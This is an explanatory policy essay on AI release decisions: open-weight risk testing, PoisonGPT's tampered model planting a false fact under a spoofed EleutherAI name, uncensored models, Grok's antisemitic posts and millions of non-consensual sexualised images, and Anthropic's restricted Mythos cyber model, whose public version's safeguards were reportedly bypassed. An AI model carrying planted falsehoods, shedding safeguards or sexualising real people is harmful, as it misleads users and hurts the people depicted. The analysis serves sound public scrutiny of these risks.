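According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after the extra training, the model did not reach the company's High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before that training.

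This test was a much better basis for a release than a refusal rate. It probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and its open rivals, since the team didn't give those models the same extra training. It may also have understated what an attacker could achieve, because the team used fairly small datasets and simple tools. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, since OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and cut them off, which it can't do with gpt-oss once people have downloaded it.

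Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases can raise risk to a dangerous level in small steps, which was the weakness of OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2. They therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

Other developers have published less. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

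### Documented misuse

The clearest harm from open weights so far is fake intimate pictures. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had used open models to make vast numbers of them over the previous two years, with real victims. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically stop the models from spreading. The researchers recommend acting against the versions people tailor for this purpose and the sites that distribute the pictures.

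Licences haven't prevented misuse either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

For large language models the record looked better, at least until 2024. Bateman and colleagues, a group that included people from AI companies, universities and civil society, found no compelling evidence that any major company had published an open model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgement tentative. Counts of known incidents also tend to make open models look safer than they are, because developers usually can't see what people do with them.

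Closed models have also caused serious incidents, including the attacks of summer 2026. This supports the July signatories' complaint that people too readily assume closed systems are safe.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model may achieve little if an open model soon matches it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by taking an open model's overall benchmark score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

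How far open models lag behind those of the leading companies depends on what is measured. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. In cybersecurity, where the dispute matters most, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind. All these figures may understate the leading companies' advantage, since those companies may have had their models for months before releasing them.

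The gap hasn't steadily closed, either. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. But open models have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, a difference of only five weeks. A model that is a few months behind can still be good enough for most work and most crimes.

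Supporters of openness can argue that a short delay doesn't justify restricting models. Keeping weights closed delays criminals by perhaps half a year, but it also denies the weights to researchers and small firms. If someone else will publish a similar model anyway, publishing first adds little risk.

The same figures can support restricting open release. OpenAI judged on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one could match Astra around March or April 2027, and anyone could remove its safeguards. On this view, governments and developers have little time to repair software and agree on tests for open models.

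As with GPT-2, much depends on whether all the capable developers hold back. Even if one doesn't, the few months the others gain are valuable if defenders use them. A short delay also doesn't show that restriction has no effect, because there would be no delay if OpenAI and Anthropic published their weights on launch day.

### Opening models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes making each model as open as its developer can show to be safe. Government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology, would set the thresholds and describe how to test for them. Models would then fall into roughly four groups:

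- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already vet their users.
- Other people could work with a risky model in a closed environment without receiving the weights, which is a form of structured access.
- Some future models might never be safe enough to open at all.

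A model could become more open later if researchers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but *Beyond the Binary* considers the current ones immature.

Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of the plan, because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. Careful vetting would reduce leaks, but one is enough to make a model public. The closed environment is better for a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, though it would limit researchers who need to alter the weights.

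The July letter, though not a response to this proposal, conflicts with it over who bears the burden of proof. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Under the tiered plan, the developer of an advanced model must show that it is safe before publishing it. Nobody can prove that a model will never help a criminal, so a strict standard could keep useful models closed for years. But if governments wait for demonstrated harm, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers. Bateman and colleagues suggest a middle course called "precautionary friction", in which developers would give the most advanced models extra testing and a period of limited access before publishing any weights. Because a mistaken release of weights can't be reversed and a delay is only temporary, these steps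 are reasonable for the few models near a dangerous threshold, though not for the rest.

Release norms that add friction only slow developers who accept them. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been much less risky, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common test.

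## The case for releases that shock or lift restrictions

Supporters of open release accept that some people will misuse a model. Other developers have deliberately released models that deceive, offend or refuse almost nothing. Some argue that people will learn from a shocking demonstration what they would ignore in a paper. Others argue that adults should choose their own limits rather than have developers refuse requests on their behalf.

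### A tampered model on Hugging Face

In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to certify where AI models come from, set out to show that people who download a model can't tell what has been done to it. It altered GPT-J, the open-weight model Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise answer much as before. Mithril uploaded the altered model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J.

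In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that builds a history tutor on such a model without knowing about the change. They ran the original and the altered model through a standard benchmark and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1 per cent. That result is weak evidence, because the benchmark tests how well a model recognises hate speech and has no questions about the moon. Still, benchmarks can miss this kind of change, since nobody can write a test for every fact that someone might alter.

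Other researchers had already published a way to edit single facts in a model, and had used it to make one place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so PoisonGPT added little to the science. But it brought the problem to people who don't read such papers, which is what defenders of shocking demonstrations want.

The false name is harder to defend. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that it didn't belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention that the model had been tampered with. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload, whereas Kilcher had at least told the company about GPT-4chan. After more than 40 downloads, Hugging Face disabled the page under its rule against intentionally deceptive content. Huynh and Hardouin say it acted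 because Mithril had publicly admitted what the model was.

Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded PoisonGPT probably knew about the tampering and wanted to study it. If so, the upload did little harm, but it also didn't show that the false name would fool anyone. It showed only that Hugging Face would host a tampered model without noticing, which Mithril could have shown under its own name. Mithril moved the model to its own page after Hugging Face disabled the original page.

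Hugging Face agreed that users need to know where models come from and that current checks can miss tampering, but it called Mithril's framing an advertisement. Huynh's comment that more coordination could have helped "to properly market our findings" is consistent with that description. Mithril's commercial interest doesn't make its finding false, but it did give the company a reason to prefer the version that would attract the most attention.

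### ToxiGen

The project behind *ToxiGen*, the benchmark that PoisonGPT passed, also produced offensive material on purpose, but with much less drama. Automatic hate speech filters often flag harmless sentences because they mention a minority, and miss hateful ones that contain no slurs. To help filters learn the difference, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful and half harmless.

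They then trained two existing filters on the statements and tested them on three collections of human-written text. Both improved on all three. On one collection, the first filter's score rose from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second filter gained less, between 0.05 and 0.09.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also asked raters whether a person or a machine had written each of 792 statements. For about 90 per cent of the statements, most of the raters who saw them thought a person had written them. Kilcher had wanted to know something similar when he ran his bots on 4chan, but the ToxiGen team used 156 screened crowd workers who knew what they were judging. The ToxiGen test was less realistic, because single sentences are easier to pass off as human than days of forum posts, but it did not involve deceiving forum users.

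The team acknowledged that others could use its methods to mass-produce hate speech, including text that gets past filters. It answered that ignoring this possibility wouldn't make it go away, and that the same work could help the people hate speech targets. This answer is incomplete, because publishing a method can make abuse easier even when the danger already exists. But the improved filters are evidence of a benefit, and the team released models for detecting hate speech, not one trained to post it.

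### When a demonstration is defensible

PoisonGPT and ToxiGen suggest five questions to ask about a demonstration:

| Question | PoisonGPT | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Did it have a stated question? | Yes: can a tampered model spread unnoticed? | Yes: can machine-written examples improve filters? |
| Did it expose as few people as possible? | No, it used a public page with a misleading name | Largely, in the experiment; the data then became public |
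| Did it warn those affected? | Only in part, and Hugging Face didn't know about the upload | Yes, the paper carries a warning and raters knew their task |
| Could anyone stop it? | Hugging Face could close the page but not recall the copies | Not once others had the data |
| Did it publish its results? | Yes, along with a promotion for Mithril's product | Yes, with the tests and their limits |

The second question usually separates a demonstration from a stunt. If a version involving fewer people would show the same thing, the extra exposure only attracts attention. Attention can be a legitimate aim, but a developer can seek it by publicising the result afterwards, without involving more people in the experiment.

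Warning a platform about a test sometimes undermines it, because staff who expect a tampered model will look for it. Companies that hire people to test their security solve this by having a manager agree to the test without telling the rest of the staff. Mithril could have asked someone senior at Hugging Face for permission, just as the Zurich researchers could have asked the forum's moderators. If Hugging Face had refused, Mithril could still have published its analysis and shown the altered model to volunteers.

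A demonstration that meets these conditions can still be shocking. The important point is that either the people who take the risk or someone responsible for protecting them has agreed to it.

### Hartford's defence of uncensored models

The argument from user choice doesn't require a release to teach anyone anything. In 2023 Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published versions of several open-weight chat models that refuse far fewer requests than the originals. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, gives four reasons why people should be able to get them:

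- Culture: the models he started from had learned their limits from ChatGPT, which he thinks reflects American popular culture and a liberal bias. People of other countries, religions and parties should have models that suit them.
- Legitimate uses: a novelist may need help with a murderer, and erotic role play between an adult and a machine is legal. Wanting to know how a bomb works is also very different from building one.
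- Ownership: a model on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a car does.
- Building: people who want to give a model their own limits need to start with one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

The first and last reasons support letting different communities set their own limits, not removing limits altogether. They also don't show that Hartford's models are neutral. He wanted to remove bias as well as refusals, and a reader asked in the comments whether he would just be adding his own bias.

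His examples of legitimate uses are more convincing. Refusing to write a villain's dialogue protects nobody, and an adult who writes erotic fiction about invented adults needs no one else's consent. Neither does someone who talks privately to one of the 4chan models that v2ray uploaded in 2025.

The argument from ownership is weaker. Hartford tells users that they are responsible for what they do with a model, as they would be with a knife. But people can hurt others with a knife, and punishing them afterwards requires finding them and may not undo the damage. He also assumes that the user is an adult who has thought about the choice. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI* reported that the investment firm had given Hartford a grant, under a headline warning that such AI would tell people how to kill themselves. A downloaded model cannot reliably distinguish a curious adult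 from a child or someone in crisis.

Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions. So his essay defends running an unrestricted model on a person's own machine, but not offering one on a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In November 2023, Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok, a chatbot with fewer restrictions, for the social network X. xAI promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and told people who hate humour not to use it. This is a version of the argument from choice, which holds that anyone who dislikes Grok can leave it alone.

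Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies to users in public. On 8 July 2025 the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

xAI deleted posts and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours. According to xAI, the change brought in old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and led it to echo extremist posts by users. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. If that is right, testing the model alone would have missed the problem, and xAI needed to test the whole product each time it changed the instructions.

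Neither the Jewish people Grok insulted nor the users who came across its posts had chosen this, although some users had tried to provoke it into saying such things, and one could say that they got what they chose.

### Millions of sexualised images

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let users create adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. On X, users increasingly replied to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the person or put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to get around any safeguards.

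Such requests had appeared by May 2025 and became much more common in December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

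This fourteenfold rise included harmless images, and because the trend was already growing, it isn't clear how much of the rise Musk caused. But users could already make these edits before his post, so the rise shows how much use of a model can change when a feature becomes famous. An assessment of the model's abilities alone wouldn't capture that change.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. AI Forensics published the first results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published its estimate on 22 January, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes it.

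| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Automated analysis, with Google's Gemini estimating ages | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, not all in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
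| CCDH | A random 20,000 of about 4.6 million, from 29 December to about 8 January | An AI tool, then scaling up to the total | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 images of children |

The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also didn't look at what users had asked for, so its count of 3 million includes images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. The number of people Grok undressed without their consent is therefore unknown. CCDH and Musk were on bad terms, as he had sued it over earlier research, but the separate estimate by Conger and colleagues also ran into the millions.

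The figure for children comes from 101 images in CCDH's sample, each of which stands for about 230 in the total. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure would be appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is an estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's definition isn't a legal one.

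### Whose choice it was

Users chose to make these images, but the people in them suffered most of the harm. AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post, and 83 per cent of those who requested images appeared to be men. Conger and colleagues report that one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself.

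A defender of Grok could say that it added little risk because other tools for undressing people in photographs already existed. But Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, pointed out that none had been so easy to use or built into such a large platform. X also published the images automatically, so Grok could make one and show it to the victim's followers in one step.

The argument from choice can justify part of what xAI offered. It supports a private mode for adults who want sexual pictures of invented adults. Hartford's analogy with tools a person owns doesn't extend to sexualising a photograph of someone else, because the user can't consent on that person's behalf. xAI could have offered the private mode while refusing to sexualise photographs of real people. It would still have made mistakes, but users wouldn't have got sexualised images of real people just by asking.

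### What xAI changed

At first, xAI and Musk held users responsible for what Grok produced. xAI's terms say users "own and are responsible for" its output, and on 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 7 and 8 January, he posted or shared at least 30 messages celebrating Grok's users and features, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

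On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but also let X charge for the feature. X went further on 14 January, saying it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

The changes had a clear effect on X, where AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. But the changes didn't extend to Grok's website and app. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and that most depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of this may have been the private adult fiction that Hartford defends, but AI Forensics also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people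 it suspected were minors.

Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it the people in them hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit deepfakes.

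xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it had all the controls of structured access. The fall in early January shows that it could make a large difference when it tried. Structured access gives a company the means to prevent harm, but it doesn't give the company a reason to use them. Internal documents reported by The Washington Post suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle notes.

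### What regulators did

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within days of each other in January. All three had restored access by 1 February, after the company added safeguards or promised to. The blocks were crude because they also stopped ordinary uses of Grok, but they put pressure on xAI while the abuse was still going on. X announced its main restriction the same week, though it was also facing criticism and investigations elsewhere.

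The investigations have been much slower. The European Commission opened one in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports, which the company wrote itself, did not assess Grok, the chatbot it had built into its service. Vergnolle also found that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

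In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January. On 14 October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, and it hasn't yet made a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover it.

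Apple and Google could have acted faster, since many people get the Grok app through their stores. Their rules prohibit apps that undress people in images, and they had removed smaller apps that did this. Yet Engadget reported that both still offered Grok in late January. Hugging Face had blocked GPT-4chan within about a week, but that model was the work of a single YouTuber.

An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs another law when it hasn't enforced the ones it has. The slow investigation of X supports her, but according to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's website and app, where users could make the most explicit images. A ban on the tools could close that gap if regulators enforce it faster than they have investigated X.

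## When a company calls its model too dangerous to release

xAI drew attention to Grok by promising fewer restrictions than its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic drew attention to a model by withholding it. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and attacking flaws in software that only selected organisations could use it. By the end of that week, according to Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an emergency meeting about it.

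Critics called the announcement a publicity stunt, and supporters called it responsible. Both could be right, because a true warning can also help sell a product.

### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

The model's existence was already public before the launch, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post about it two weeks earlier, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April the company published a system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* puts at 244 pages. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

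*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement, claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

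*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team used Mythos to search for security flaws. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked Mythos in a short paragraph to find a flaw, and let it read the code and test its guesses. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked the reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

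Mythos was also much better than earlier models at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. This strengthens the case for restricting access, because restrictions work best against amateurs.

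Like GPT-2's, the launch statement did not use the words "too dangerous", although it warned that the consequences "could be severe". In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks it tracks, such as help with biological weapons, to be low. A footnote adds that the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic may therefore have been more careful than its rules required, but outsiders had no rule to check the decision against.

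### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic limited them to defensive security work and offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

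On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic picked its partners privately.

The defensive terms may not have applied to everyone. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a report that the US National Security Agency was using the model for attacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If the report is right, at least one attacker was using Mythos while Anthropic described the programme as a way to protect defenders.

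### What the sceptics asked

Mashable reported that Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how many of Mythos's reports were false alarms, how the model compared with existing security tools, or how much checking people had done by hand. Thousands of flaws would be impressive if nearly all were real and other tools had missed them, but much less so if people had picked them out from a huge number of false alarms. Khlaaf suspected that Anthropic's vague wording was meant to attract investment, and argued that withholding the model stopped experts from testing the claims.

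The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had similar doubts about the tests. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in cybersecurity who couldn't tell under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws or what part people had played. Marcus credited Anthropic for its restraint, but later wrote on X that Mythos was "not some off-trend exponential gain".

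Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, cites Philo Groves's observation that the Firefox attacks Anthropic chose as an example worked only with some common protections switched off, and used flaws that Opus had already found. The comparison with Opus is still informative because both models attacked the same flaws, but 181 exploits in that test don't show that Mythos could have broken into an ordinary person's browser.

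Newport also cites an experiment by Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, in which all eight cheap open-weight models tested spotted a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out under Newport's article, AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint. Mythos had to locate that piece among the rest of the code, which is most of the work of finding a flaw.

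*オープンAIを逆転！／アンソロピックは「飢餓マーケティング」巧者* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, accused Anthropic of "hunger marketing", or keeping a product scarce so that people want it more. Restricting a model to about 50 prominent organisations could have that effect whether or not the model is dangerous.

Carlini and colleagues had admitted in April that some of their claims were hard to verify. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers, so the researchers published hashes of their reports instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check whether it matches the hash from April. A match proves that Anthropic had the report at the time, but not that the flaw was serious or that another tool would have missed it.

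### The British government's tests

Khlaaf was only partly right that outsiders couldn't test Mythos, because Anthropic had given early access to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

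The second kind of test is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing it completely takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos did this in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had succeeded, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

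AISI noted that the test networks had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools, and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

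In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which captured The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. Still, AISI wasn't selling Mythos, and its results show that the danger was real for badly protected networks.

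### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

Marcus's claim about the trend turned out to be wrong for exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had found the two models about equal, but they had used an earlier version of Mythos or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

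The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws, because earlier models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in model use, enough for at least 5,000 searches like the one of OpenBSD.

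Results from curl, a heavily checked program that transfers data over the internet, give some support to this. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Only one of Mythos's five reports identified a real security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did much better than the earlier tools.

But if older models were already good at this, the general warning about AI and software security was more urgent, even if Anthropic had less reason to single out Mythos. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying AI-written security reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to real. Willison also found the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. He thought calling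 a model too dangerous was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was justified.

### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic gave Khlaaf some of the missing numbers about six weeks later, in a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the status, as of 22 May, of the flaws Mythos rated high or critical, the two most serious levels.

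| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Fewer than one in ten of the checked reports was a false alarm, which is good for an automated tool. But more than a third were false or less serious than Mythos had estimated. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. That early sample seems to have overstated how accurate the ratings were.

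Maintainers, who know how people use their software, rated fewer flaws as serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

Garrity, whose company sells data on software flaws, also doubted Anthropic's low rate of false alarms, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than maintainers had fixed (202). This comparison is misleading, since most of the findings were still waiting for a maintainer to examine them. Only 9 per cent of the findings in the record had been withdrawn, though that share could rise as maintainers examine the rest. Garrity was right that the figures didn't match, since Anthropic's dashboard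 showed 421 repairs, more than twice as many as its detailed record. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some details stay hidden until a waiting period ends, which may account for part of the difference.

Maintainers have repaired few of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severity levels by 22 May, of which maintainers had repaired 97, or 6 per cent. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087, and maintainers had repaired 629, or 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include flaws that other Claude models found.

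In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low count in May "fishy" and called the project "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic explained the count by saying that maintainers normally get 90 days, that it might be missing some repairs, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May, so overload is probably the main reason.

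A low repair count means that fewer people outside Anthropic have confirmed its claims. It doesn't show that the company invented the danger, since attackers can still use unrepaired flaws. The best confirmation comes from organisations that spent their own time on repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

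### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, an improved version of Mythos that only approved users received. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the main safeguard passes risky requests for help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models.

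Axios stressed how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. As late as 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop" the safeguards it needed.

Anthropic answered that the danger was the same but the safeguards had changed. It had said that making them both strong and precise was hard, and for Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the system would turn away some legitimate work. This is a reasonable way to release a dangerous model sooner. But Penn also said that people inside and outside the company had tested Fable 5 before its release. They can hardly have done all that testing in a week, so the safeguards were probably well advanced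 when Anthropic wrote that they didn't exist.

Sceptics could also point to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without a wave of disastrous attacks following. Epoch AI replied that Mythos was considerably better at writing exploits, and that wide access to such abilities would force everyone to repair software much faster. On the technology policy site Techdirt, *mythos* (Masnick and Gellis, 2026) judged that the truth lay somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution, and reported that people in the industry thought the tool was good but "not magical". By then the US government had suspended access to Fable 5, after someone found a way around its safeguards.

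The nine weeks gave defenders a short head start. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed when Fable 5 came out, so the public's safety depended heavily on the safeguards.

### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's wish to attract customers and investors is a reason to check its claims about a model's dangers, and the results of the checks show whether to believe them. A locksmith who tells a customer that her lock is easy to pick will also make money if she believes him, so she has good reason to ask for a demonstration. If he opens the lock in ten seconds, his motive no longer matters much, and a locksmith with no interest in the sale could also be wrong.

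Other people in this dispute had interests too. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that security companies and the staff who protect firms from hackers have reasons to emphasise the worst case. Their alarm therefore does little to confirm Anthropic's. AISLE, which made Mythos look less special, also had an interest because it sells security products.

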